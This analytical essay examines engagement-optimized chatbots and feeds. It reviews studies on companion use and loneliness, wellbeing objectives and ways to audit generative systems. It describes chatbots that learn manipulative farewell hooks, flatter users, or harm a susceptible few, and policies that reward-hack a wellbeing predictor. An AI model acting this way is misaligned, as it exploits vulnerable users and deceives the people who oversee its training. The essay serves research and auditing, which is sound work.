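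The appeal of warmth also had a limit, as people liked the moderately warm version, at a multiplier of 0.5, more than the warmest one and grew more attached to it. An optimizer that could adjust only this kind of warmth would stop well short of the maximum. Judging by their replies to test prompts, typical models released in 2025 were at about 0.28, so they could still be made more engaging. The limit supports the skeptics' argument that people resist being pushed too far, but training could change much more about a chatbot than its warmth.

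The neutral result for health applies only to the difference between warm and cold chatbots, because everyone in the main trial used a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had a single conversation, but they didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. In the main trial, people who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Compared with the single-conversation group, the politics group had improved and the personal group had stayed about the same. So the gap may come more from a benefit the personal group missed than from direct harm.

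OpenAI and MIT ran another four-week trial with a similar limitation. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to use text or voice and to discuss different kinds of topics, and collected more than 300,000 messages. The assigned conditions did not significantly affect how people fared, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, socialized less with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use.

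The second finding is correlational, because Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use. Heavy use might have made people lonelier, or people who were having a lonely month might have talked to the chatbot more.

### Lonely people and heavy users

Surveys of people who already use companions have the same problem. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. About 12% said that companionship was their main reason for using it, and their wellbeing was 0.48 lower than other users' on a standardized scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). The gap was larger among people who used the chatbots intensively or shared more about themselves.

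The survey doesn't suggest that all heavy use is harmful, since people who used Character.AI more intensively for any purpose tended to have higher wellbeing. Someone who spends hours writing adventure stories with a chatbot may be enjoying a hobby, but an engagement metric can't distinguish them from someone who has nobody else to talk to.

It is also hard to say who uses a chatbot for companionship. Only 12% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using one, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Of the 237 people who shared their chat histories, nearly 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, in which a romance may be part of a story.

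People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship, which fits the idea that loneliness leads people to chatbots. A Stanford HAI headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests the reverse, but a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a second survey, about 12 months after the team's first, which 439 of the 1,182 participants answered. After controlling for earlier wellbeing and later use, the researchers found that heavier or more personal use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. They did find small indirect links, of −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations. Heavy users at the start tended to be heavy users a year later, and heavy users at that point had lower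 wellbeing.

Heavy users also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of that last link. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing all at once, so it can't show whether companions take time away from friends. Someone whose friends had moved away during the year, for example, would spend less time with people, feel worse and perhaps talk to a chatbot more.

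The follow-up has two further weaknesses. Nearly 63% of the original participants didn't return, and the most intensive chatbot users were especially likely to be missing. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully recover what happened to the people who left. About half of the original participants had also used Character.AI for more than a year before the study began. If companions do most of their harm in the first few months, adjusting for wellbeing at the first survey would remove that harm from the results.

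In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn tried to separate the effect of chatbot use on loneliness from the effect of loneliness on chatbot use. They followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, surveying them four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

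Loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other. A lonely person might turn to a chatbot, see friends less often as a result and become lonelier. But the evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use comes from the broader measure, while the evidence for the reverse comes from one question. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

A study presented at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference, also found both benefits and risks. It combined users' own accounts with comparisons of social media posts. Users valued the emotional support and the chance to practice social situations, but several kinds of distressed language became more common in companion users' posts, according to a summary in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026). Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* stresses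 that the effects depend heavily on context. People often start using a companion during a bad period, and even a careful comparison of posts may not fully account for this.

### What a monthly average can hide

A trial that finds no average effect can miss serious harm to a few people. Suppose a warm chatbot lowered the emotional health of 2% of its users by one standard deviation, a large effect, and left everyone else unchanged. The average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, well within the margin of error in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. That trial would have included only about 40 susceptible people across all five versions of the chatbot. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained showed this pattern of harm, treating most users well while harming a few.

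Slow harm would be equally hard to see. If a companion lowered everyone's emotional health by 0.02 standard deviations a month, a four-week trial of this size probably wouldn't detect it. After two years at that rate, the loss would be nearly half a standard deviation. Benefits could also build up unnoticed, since someone who practices difficult conversations with a chatbot may not make a friend until months later.

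The trials also don't show that training a chatbot for engagement causes the harm. De Freitas and colleagues wrote the manipulative farewells into their experiment, and Kirk and colleagues adjusted warmth directly. Neither team compared a chatbot trained for engagement with one trained for something else and then measured how users fared. Chai came close in its 2023 A/B tests, which randomly assigned people to a chatbot that selected its replies for engagement or one that didn't. To learn whether the longer conversations were good for people, the company would also have needed to ask both groups, perhaps a year later, how lonely they were and how often they saw their friends. It would have had to survey people who had stopped using the app too, since a retention metric can't distinguish a user who left because the chatbot was dull from one who no longer needed it.

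## Writing an objective that includes wellbeing

A wellbeing objective counts how users fare as well as how much they use the product. To train a chatbot on one, a company needs a measure that arrives quickly, because it can't wait a year for a loneliness survey with every update. The fastest measures are often the weakest indicators of wellbeing. The last column of the table lists ways a generator could raise each measure without helping anyone.

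| Target | What it measures | Delay | Main cost | Possible exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior after the click | Whether people watch, share or complain | Seconds to minutes | Very little, since apps already record it | Start arguments that keep people in the comments |
| Satisfaction surveys | How people feel about an item | Seconds | Interruptions, and few answers | Please people briefly, while they answer |
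| Regret surveys | Whether the time fitted what people value | Hours to weeks | Following up with people later | Persuade people that the time was well spent |
| Predicted survey answers | What a model expects people to answer | None, once trained | Regular surveys to keep the model accurate | Find content that the model overrates |
| Long-term retention | Whether people keep coming back | Months to years | Large groups that don't get new features | Create a need that returns every evening |
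| Judgments on reflection | What people want after thinking about it | Weeks to months | A lot of each participant's time | Change what people want |
| Written standards scored by a model | Whether an item meets stated criteria | None | Writing the criteria and scoring every item | Copy phrases that the model associates with quality |

### Behavior after the click

*HGenPush* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Kuaishou uses to choose videos for each user's push notifications. Like OneRec, it generates the identifiers of existing videos rather than new videos. Training on clicks alone leads to clickbait, because a notification can win a click by promising more than the video delivers. Kuaishou therefore added reinforcement learning that rewards the system for each video a person watches after opening a notification.

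| What the person does | Points |
|---|---|
| Watches long enough to count as a valid play, opens the creator's profile or lingers in the comments | +2 each |
| Likes, follows, shares or comments | +1 each |
| Leaves after a short play | −2 |
| Marks the video as disliked | −5 |
| Reports the video | −10 |

The points add up, and training favors videos that score above the average for the same session. In a live test against a version trained only on clicks, the share of videos that people finished rose 0.90%, the like rate rose 0.75% and the forwarding rate rose 7.57%. Liang and colleagues had also tried giving more weight to training examples with longer watch times, but that made the model worse at its main task. The right video appeared among its top 100 suggestions 33.9% of the time, down from 39.6%. With the points system, the figure was 39.4%.

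These signals are more informative than a click, but they all still measure engagement. An infuriating video earns 5 points when someone watches it, lingers in the comments and joins the argument, while a useful repair video earns only 2 when someone watches it and then goes off to fix the sink. A dislike would cancel the infuriating video's 5 points, but dislikes are rare. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a month of Kuaishou data and found that only about 29% of users rejected even one video by reporting it or asking not to see it recommended. Of those users, 60% rejected fewer than one video in a thousand. They also watched about the same proportion of the videos they rejected as of the others, so watch time can't show which videos users dislike but don't reject.

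### Asking people, and predicting their answers

Kuaishou also asks viewers directly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes placing the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" under about 0.5% of the videos people watched. Fewer than 2% of these questionnaires got a response, or less than one answer per 10,000 views. To keep clicks from outweighing the answers, the researchers handled the answers in a separate part of the ranking model, which then adjusts the main ranking.

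In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose 0.9% and 0.5%, dissatisfied answers fell 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both. Li and colleagues argue that the survey is valid because satisfied viewers also watch and like more, but the survey adds information only when its answers differ from what behavior suggests. It also appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so it misses videos that people reject at once and any regret they feel later.

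Guo, Xu and Fu (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, took a screenshot of 17 Android users' phones every five seconds for a week and asked the users about their experience. People were most likely to regret viewing comments and algorithmically recommended content. The sample is tiny, but the finding counts against a reward that gives two points for lingering in the comments. The timing of the question matters too, because earlier research cited in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) shows that people regret what they did more in the short term and what they failed to do more in the long run. A survey the same evening might record regret about an hour spent on videos but miss later regret about not calling a friend.

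Because so few people answer, platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer. Meta asks some Facebook users how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5, and boosts videos that its model predicts users will rate highly. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), this increased high ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ratings by 6.84% and raised engagement by 5.2% in an A/B test with over 10 million users. The model is wrong about more than a third of the videos it identifies as good matches. A video can also match someone's interests without benefiting them, as in the earlier example of the person trying to stop gambling.

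*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Such a weak predictor can still improve rankings on average, but a generator could exploit its many errors.

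### Whether people come back

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at UC Berkeley, defends retention as a target in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*. Stray argues that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it.

Some long experiments support using retention instead of short-term activity, because the early effects later reversed. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed many of the ranking terms that reward quality from some users' feeds. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and overtook the comparison group within three months.

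However, people can return to something they don't value. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether survey answers about a video help predict who will come back the next day. Answers about how likely people were to return for more posts like it raised a prediction model's accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers to "Was this video worth your time?" made no significant difference. One answer about one video is a crude measure of what someone gets from an app, but this result gives little support to the idea that people come back because their time was well spent.

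Meta then used predicted intention to return in its ranking for 14 days. "Not interested" feedback fell 2.6%, while sessions per user rose only 0.03%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that users benefited in the longer term. Retention is an even riskier target for a companion app, since it could reward short-lived relief from loneliness.

### Judgments on reflection

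*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) separates how much an item enriches a person from how much it tempts them, much as the potato-chip model separates two selves. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of proposals by researchers and policy experts, recommends designing for what people "prefer or aspire to over the long term". To learn what people want over the long term, platforms need data other than engagement, such as surveys.

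General wellbeing is harder still to use as a training signal. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move it by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in wellbeing between users with a new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. A platform would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. A large company could run a test of that size before a major launch, but it can't measure how each video or reply affects wellbeing.

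Narrower questions can pick up smaller changes, and one workshop participant advised that "a narrow scope works". When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavorably with others fell 2%, although general wellbeing didn't change.

### Standards that a model can score

A company can also write down what it considers good content and have a language model score every item. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings of this general kind on 9,386 people in the United States. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension rearranged, replaced or added posts in their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. One ranking moved posts higher if they showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find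 valuable.

Across all five rankings, hostility toward the other party fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, roughly the amount it has recently grown in two and a half years, on average. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their wellbeing didn't measurably change.

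The effect on hostility is small, but it was measured over six months of ordinary use. The result also shows that a standard can work as intended without making users happier. The people who wrote these posts did not know that a model would score their writing for compassion, whereas a generator trained on the score could learn to raise it by opening sales pitches with "I'm curious what others think".

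### Gaining utility at little cost in engagement

Companies might resist these measures because they expect to lose engagement. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) presents a model in which the loss can be tiny. A platform repeatedly shows a person two items, and the person picks whichever is worth more to them at that moment, or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to everyone. Niche items are worth −1 to most people but (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of them. If p is 1%, a niche item is worth 99 to one person in a hundred and its average value is zero.

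When p is small enough, the platform maximizes engagement by always showing two popular items, and the person picks one of them 84% of the time. The "utility-aware" policy starts with one popular item and one niche item. People who dislike the niche item then pick something only 76% of the time, but the policy learns from their choices and switches to showing them two popular items, while niche fans keep getting niche items. As p approaches zero, the switch takes an average of only 1.1 rounds.

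The result depends on how much weight the platform gives to each future round compared with the one before it.

| Weight on the next round | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

A patient platform therefore gives up about a thousandth of its engagement for a large gain in utility, without measuring utility. All of the gain goes to the few people who love niche items, and everyone else does slightly worse during the first rounds. Besbes and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations where the platform didn't know in advance how much people valued each type.

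The model assumes that people choose what is best for them. If they also choose what tempts them, the same policy could discover one person's love of organ music and another's weakness for gambling videos, and it would keep supplying both. A generator could make such niche content itself, which would help the first person and harm the second.

### Weights, limits and penalties

Suppose a company has a wellbeing measure, W, for the change in users' average wellbeing compared with the current product. Zero means no change, and the company wants W to stay at zero or above. It could maximize any of the following:

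weighted sum: engagement + w × W

hard limit: engagement, counting only policies with W ≥ 0

penalty: engagement − λ × max(0, 0 − W)

The penalty depends on how far W falls below the floor, as in Kuaishou's reward for video ads. If W is −0.08, the shortfall is 0.08. The table applies the penalty to three imaginary policies.

| Policy | Engagement | W | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 | Score, λ = 10, if a predictor overrates A's W by 0.10 |
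|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | −0.08 | 1.02 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| B | 1.06 | −0.01 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With λ = 1, B scores highest even though it breaches the floor, because its extra engagement outweighs the small penalty. C scores highest once λ is above 6. If the floor were a hard limit, C would be chosen without any need to tune λ.

A penalty that is strict enough for a catalog may be too weak for a generator. Suppose the company keeps λ at 10 and a generator finds a policy with the same W as A but an engagement of 2.00. That policy scores 1.20, so it beats C, but a hard limit would still reject it. A weighted sum can fail in the same way, but unlike the penalty, it rewards improvements above the floor. Under the penalty, C would score the same if its W were 0.50.

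Hard limits are difficult to apply because estimates of W are uncertain. If W is in standard deviations and the company surveys 5,000 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.02. B could then easily be harmless and C harmful, so the company has to decide whether uncertainty should count for or against a launch. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people, so separate floors for vulnerable groups would help. Cunningham and colleagues cite a YouTube project that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it.

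De Toni and colleagues show how a hard limit can work in a feed. Their method maximizes relevance while capping the expected share of videos that users will reject. It filters the ranked list without retraining the ranker, and it can fill the gaps with videos the user has already watched without complaint. To set the filter, it uses data from n users whom it keeps aside for this purpose and requires

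n/(n + 1) × measured share of rejected videos + 1/(n + 1) ≤ cap

With 999 users and a cap of 1%, the measured share must be at most about 0.9%. The small margin allows for the limited sample. The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the sample, and a generator that keeps training may soon produce videos that don't.

In their live test, Bakhshi and colleagues lowered a video's score when the predicted probability that the viewer intended to return for similar content fell below 0.38. The penalty was proportional to the shortfall.

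### When the wellbeing measure is wrong

In the last column of the worked example, the predictor puts A's W at 0.02, so A gets no penalty and scores highest. Raising λ to a million wouldn't help, and A would pass a hard limit too. If the company uses RL to search for policies, it may keep finding ones like A, because a policy that the predictor misjudges can keep its engagement and avoid the penalty. The wellbeing measure can then be reward hacked, just as clicks can.

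New surveys are the most direct defense. With 5,000 people in each group, a new survey would probably put A's W between −0.12 and −0.04, which would expose the error. Li and colleagues' system also keeps learning from new answers, because users' interests and standards change. But a new survey can't correct an error that users share, such as sincerely reporting that they are satisfied because the system flattered them.

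The company should also judge the winning policy on data that wasn't used to choose it. Suppose it tests 20 policies that have no effect on wellbeing, and its estimate of each policy's effect has a standard error of 0.02. The best policy will appear to raise W by about 0.04 by luck alone. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* recommends splitting an experiment's data, using one part to select the winner and the other to measure its effect. This removes the inflation caused by luck but not any bias in the survey, so the company should also hold back a different measure. For example, it could train on satisfaction and check the result by asking users about regret a month later.

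Limiting how far training can move the generator gives the predictor fewer chances to fail. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule, a survey with one ten-thousandth as much data as clicks supports a KL divergence about 9 nats smaller. HGenPush has no KL penalty, because Liang and colleagues continue to train the model on clicks to keep it stable. That may be enough for a system that can only recommend real videos, but a generator would need a stricter limit.

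The company could also avoid RL and only select among the generator's drafts, as Kuaishou does with the text of its notifications. This limits the benefits as well as the risks, because a generator that rarely writes a helpful draft won't learn to write one more often.

### What developers say they optimize

In August 2025, a few months after it withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

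The same post says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits are a form of engagement, with the weaknesses of any retention measure. The post doesn't explain how OpenAI decides whether someone has done what they came for, or how much that judgment counts in training. It may be obvious when someone asked for a code fix, but not when they came because they were lonely.

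Other companies describe more specific measures. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Pinterest surveys users about qualities such as "inspiration" and "relevance" and uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch. The dating app Hinge asks people whether they met and how the date went. Hinge is unusual in asking about something that happened outside the app, where most of the benefit should be. A companion app could similarly ask whether a user had seen a friend that week.

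These examples are not typical. The institute found that few platforms optimize their feeds directly for survey answers and that many tie employees' performance targets to engagement. A team may therefore track wellbeing but still earn bonuses based on how long users spend on the platform.

### Whose idea of wellbeing

Somebody has to decide what W measures. "Were you satisfied?" and "Is this good for the world?" would lead to different feeds, and many people would not want a company to make that choice for them. The paternalism objection is that adults are entitled to decide what is good for them, and that a company claiming to know better may impose its own values or disguise its own interests.

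The history of these surveys gives critics some support. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocent-looking question that justifies a controversial decision. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The trial by Stray and colleagues raises a related problem, because less hostility between parties may be good for the country, but the people who saw the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences. A platform that adopted these rankings would give its users a less pleasant feed partly for other people's benefit.

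There is some case for letting people's choices decide, because people often choose what is good for them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalized rankings benefited consumers substantially more than a standard list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others.

An engagement objective isn't neutral either, because it favors whatever people do on impulse. The company also has to choose a default, which affects the setting people end up with. An internal Meta document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues reports that only 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure shows what people would want if they thought about it.

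The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that platforms offer several recommenders, including at least one that serves users' long-term value. It would make such a recommender the default for minors and, in its broader guidance, for everyone. It also wants platforms to publish their ranking weights and their measures of long-term value. Outsiders could then more easily challenge a company's idea of wellbeing, but someone would still have to choose the default.

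The objection is stronger when the system generates the content, because a chatbot can try to change someone's mind, while a ranking system that promotes wellbeing can hide a video. If a chatbot were rewarded for how happy users felt a month later, it might learn to talk them out of a difficult marriage or a demanding career, or into expecting less from life. OpenAI's rule for such conversations covers how ChatGPT should respond instead of the outcome it should produce. When someone asks whether to leave a partner, ChatGPT should help them think it through without giving an answer.

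Using W only as a floor also reduces the risk of paternalism, because the company would be trying to avoid leaving people worse off by their own standards rather than to maximize their happiness as the company defines it. This is easier to defend, but it doesn't settle every case. Someone might spend eight hours a day with an AI companion and report being perfectly content, while their children say their parent no longer pays attention to them.

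## Auditing a system that makes different content for each user

If a company claims that its chatbot leaves nobody worse off, outsiders need a way to check. An audit of a feed usually begins with the posts. Two inspectors can open the same video, agree on whether it breaks a rule and look up how many people saw it. A system that generates content gives them no shared item to inspect, because its reply to one person may never appear again and the same request can produce something different a minute later.

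If an auditor holds 300 conversations with a chatbot and finds nothing harmful, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such conversations are harmful. On a service with ten million of them a day, that still allows for nearly 100,000 harmful conversations daily.

The harm may not be visible in any single message either. One "before you go" does little damage, but the same hook every night for a year might be harmful. Auditors of recommender feeds already had this problem, and generation worsens it. The European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (November 2026) describes harm from endless repetition of videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos and deliberately chose ones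 that were legal and within TikTok's rules.

Deldjoo and colleagues warn that continual retraining may invalidate earlier tests. They also warn that a chatbot can lose track of what a user told it several turns ago, which a test of single replies won't show.

An auditor with a saved copy of a generative model can ask it the same question a thousand times, or replay a conversation from the middle with one sentence changed. A feed is harder to replay because its catalog changes by the minute.

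A thorough audit would start with what the company rewards and end with how users fare.

| What the auditor does | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the objective and its weights | Training records and launch criteria | Goals that managers pursue without writing them down |
| Scores matched pairs of texts | The reward model | Features that nobody thought to test |
| Compares outputs before and after training | Both versions of the generator | Habits that the earlier version already had |
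| Runs test accounts | The public product | Behavior that depends on months of real use |
| Randomizes users and surveys them | The company's cooperation | Harm that is rare, slow or outside the survey |

### Reading the objective

X publishes the weights in its ranking formula. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to publish its reward signals and their weights, the data used to train each reward model, the size of the KL penalty and the chatbot's standing instructions.

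The auditor also needs to know how the company decides which version to launch. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a chatbot purely on helpfulness, then launches the one with the highest retention. The training reward contains no engagement term, but the company is still optimizing for engagement through its choice of version.

Weights alone can also mislead, because a signal affects which reply is chosen only if it varies between candidates. Suppose the reward is 0.9 × quality + 0.1 × predicted session length. If the candidate replies score between 0.70 and 0.72 on quality, quality can change the total by at most 0.018. If their session-length scores range from 0 to 1, session length can change it by 0.1, more than five times as much. The company could truthfully say that quality makes up 90% of its reward even though session length nearly always determines which reply scores highest.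 An auditor should therefore ask for the spread of each signal as well as its weight.

### Scoring matched pairs

A reward model may favor manipulation even if no one intended it to. To test for this, the auditor has the model score pairs of replies that differ only in a suspect feature. One reply to a goodbye might be "Sleep well!" and the other "Sleep well! Before you go, there's something I want to tell you." The second reply is also longer, so the auditor needs a third version that replaces the hook with a harmless sentence of the same length. If the reward model scores the version with the hook higher than the harmless one across hundreds of goodbyes, it has learned to reward the hook.

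The size of the preference helps predict what training will do. Recall that RL usually maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If a feature adds the same amount, Δ, to the score of every reply that contains it and is otherwise unrelated to the score, then a generator that reaches the maximum will satisfy

odds of the feature after training = odds before × exp(Δ/β)

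Suppose the hook appears in 1% of replies before training and adds 0.4 to the score. After training, it would appear in about 7% of replies with β = 0.2 and about 36% with β = 0.1. A preference that looks minor in the reward model can therefore become common in the chatbot's replies. Actual training usually stops short of the maximum, so the formula can indicate a risk but doesn't reliably predict the final rate.

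This test is inexpensive and needs no users, but the auditor must have permission to score any text with the company's reward model, which outsiders rarely get. The test also finds only what the auditor suspects. Someone who tests for hooks, flattery and guilt may never check whether the reward model gives higher scores to advice that leaves a problem half solved.

### Comparing outputs before and after training

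The auditor next tests whether engagement training changed the generator in the way the matched pairs suggest. The auditor gives the same prompts to the versions from before and after that training, mixes up the replies, and has people who don't know which version wrote each reply count the suspect features. The Old Bailey experiments used a similar comparison to show that invented evidence became more common during training. For companion apps, the same comparison could separate the effect of engagement training from that of role-play.

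The auditor needs a "before" version that predates any use of engagement signals in training. If a company builds each new model on the last one, the previous release may already have learned from years of user approval, and comparing it with the new model would reveal only what the latest round of training added.

Companies also tend to change several things at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The cleanest way to isolate the effect of the engagement reward is to repeat the training with that reward set to zero and everything else the same. That may cost too much for a company's largest model, but a smaller model might show the same tendency.

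### Test accounts

Outside audits often depend on test accounts because anyone can run them. The farewell study, for example, needed only ordinary access to six apps. But averages over ordinary accounts can miss a chatbot that treats most people well and a few badly.

Suppose a chatbot misleads only 2% of users, and does so in 10% of its conversations with them. An auditor who simulates users drawn at random from the population would need about 1,500 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior once. An auditor who correctly guesses which users are susceptible, and builds a persona to match, would need 29. Auditors therefore have good reason to include personas who are lonely, grieving, very young or inclined to believe whatever the chatbot tells them. Using simulated people also avoids exposing real ones to the harm.

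Auditors can learn more by testing personas in pairs that differ in one detail. For example, two accounts could send identical messages, except that one has mentioned having nobody to talk to. If the chatbot uses a hook in 5% of its goodbyes to one and 15% of its goodbyes to the other, about 140 conversations with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor still has to read the replies, because a good chatbot should also treat a lonely person differently, perhaps by asking about old friends.

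A new account lacks the history that a real user builds up over months. The auditor can keep some accounts running for weeks and send the same goodbye on days 1, 7 and 30. But a language model playing a lonely person may not behave like one. The auditor also can't tell from test accounts why a product behaves as it does.

### Randomizing users

None of this establishes that users end up worse off. To find out, the company has to give some randomly chosen users a version trained without the engagement reward and survey both groups later. Only the company can run this experiment, although an outsider could help write the survey and analyze the answers.

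To detect a difference in wellbeing of d standard deviations, the trial needs

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With d = 0.05, this comes to about 6,300 people per group.

| What the trial looks for | People per group |
|---|---|
| An average difference of 0.05 | 6,300 |
| The same, using an earlier survey whose answers have a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones | 3,200 |
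| The same, without the earlier survey, if only 37% of people answer the final one | 17,000 invited |
| Harm of 0.5 to an unknown 2% of users, seen only in the average | 157,000 |
| Harm of 0.5 to the same 2%, identified beforehand | 63 |

A large platform could easily recruit 6,300 people per group, but a target of 0.05 standard deviations may be too coarse, because ranking changes typically move general wellbeing by less than that. If a trial of this size found no difference, the margin of error would be about 0.035 standard deviations either way. The company could rule out a large average harm but not a small one, and small harms matter on a product with hundreds of millions of users.

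The last two rows describe the same harm. Averaging across all users dilutes it to 0.01 standard deviations, so a trial that doesn't select for susceptible users needs about 2,500 times as many people. The company would have to screen around 3,150 people per group to find 63 susceptible users, and the screening questions might pick the wrong ones, but this is still far easier than surveying 157,000 per group.

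The survey should also reach people who have left the app. If the engagement version drives unhappy users away, a survey of those who remain will make that version look better than it is. Even a perfect survey of users would not measure effects on their families.

### Taxonomies and benchmarks

Auditors can use lists of possible harms to help decide what to test. The taxonomy by Herlihy and colleagues covers non-conversational recommenders that use generative models. Its less familiar harms include "sanitization", which may arise when a user's input conflicts with the designer's objectives or the model's tendencies. Attempts to make a system safer can cause some of these harms, so auditors have reason to test the filters as well as the generator.

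Their model of a recommender also distinguishes between the value a user gets from an output and the system's estimate of that value. An audit of an engagement objective is largely a search for outputs where the estimate is high and the value is low. But the taxonomy excludes conversational systems, so little of it applies to companions.

The framework by Deldjoo and colleagues covers conversations. It adapts HELM, a method for evaluating language models on many tasks using several measures. An auditor would put a shopping assistant through set scenarios, such as a long dialogue or an unfamiliar type of product, and score relevance, factual accuracy, fairness and compliance with policy separately. The auditor would also check whether the system's wording steers people's decisions and respects their autonomy. Deldjoo and colleagues support the framework with arguments from earlier research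 rather than test results, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement tool.

They point out that many different replies may suit the same user, so auditors have no single correct answer to compare with and need people or another language model to judge the replies. Research reviewed by Herlihy and colleagues finds that language models used as judges can favor longer replies, replies in a particular position and replies they wrote themselves. If engagement training makes a chatbot more talkative, such a judge might rate it as improved. Checking a sample of the scores against human judgments, and swapping the order of the replies, would reveal some of this bias.

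Several benchmarks focus on companions. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts covering 31 behaviors, based on psychological theory and user data, and classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. None of the four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4) was sold mainly as a companion, but all of them reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. The balance differed considerably between models.

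*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) uses 100 prompts. Ninety cover emotional over-attachment, violations of consent, harmful role-play, manipulative engagement and the reinforcement of social isolation, with 18 each. The other ten are ordinary technical questions, which help to show whether a system also objects to harmless requests. Some of the 90 are appropriate too, so a chatbot that refused to discuss feelings at all would not do well. Every test is a single exchange, an important limitation that the paper acknowledges, so a chatbot that becomes possessive after three weeks could pass all 100.

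*CompanionBench*, released in August 2026, tests models interactively in Chinese and English. It is designed to separate real support from a display of warmth, because a model can raise a single empathy score through flattery, which a good companion should resist. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they were the most immersive. This suggests that the qualities that make a character absorbing aren't the ones that make it supportive.

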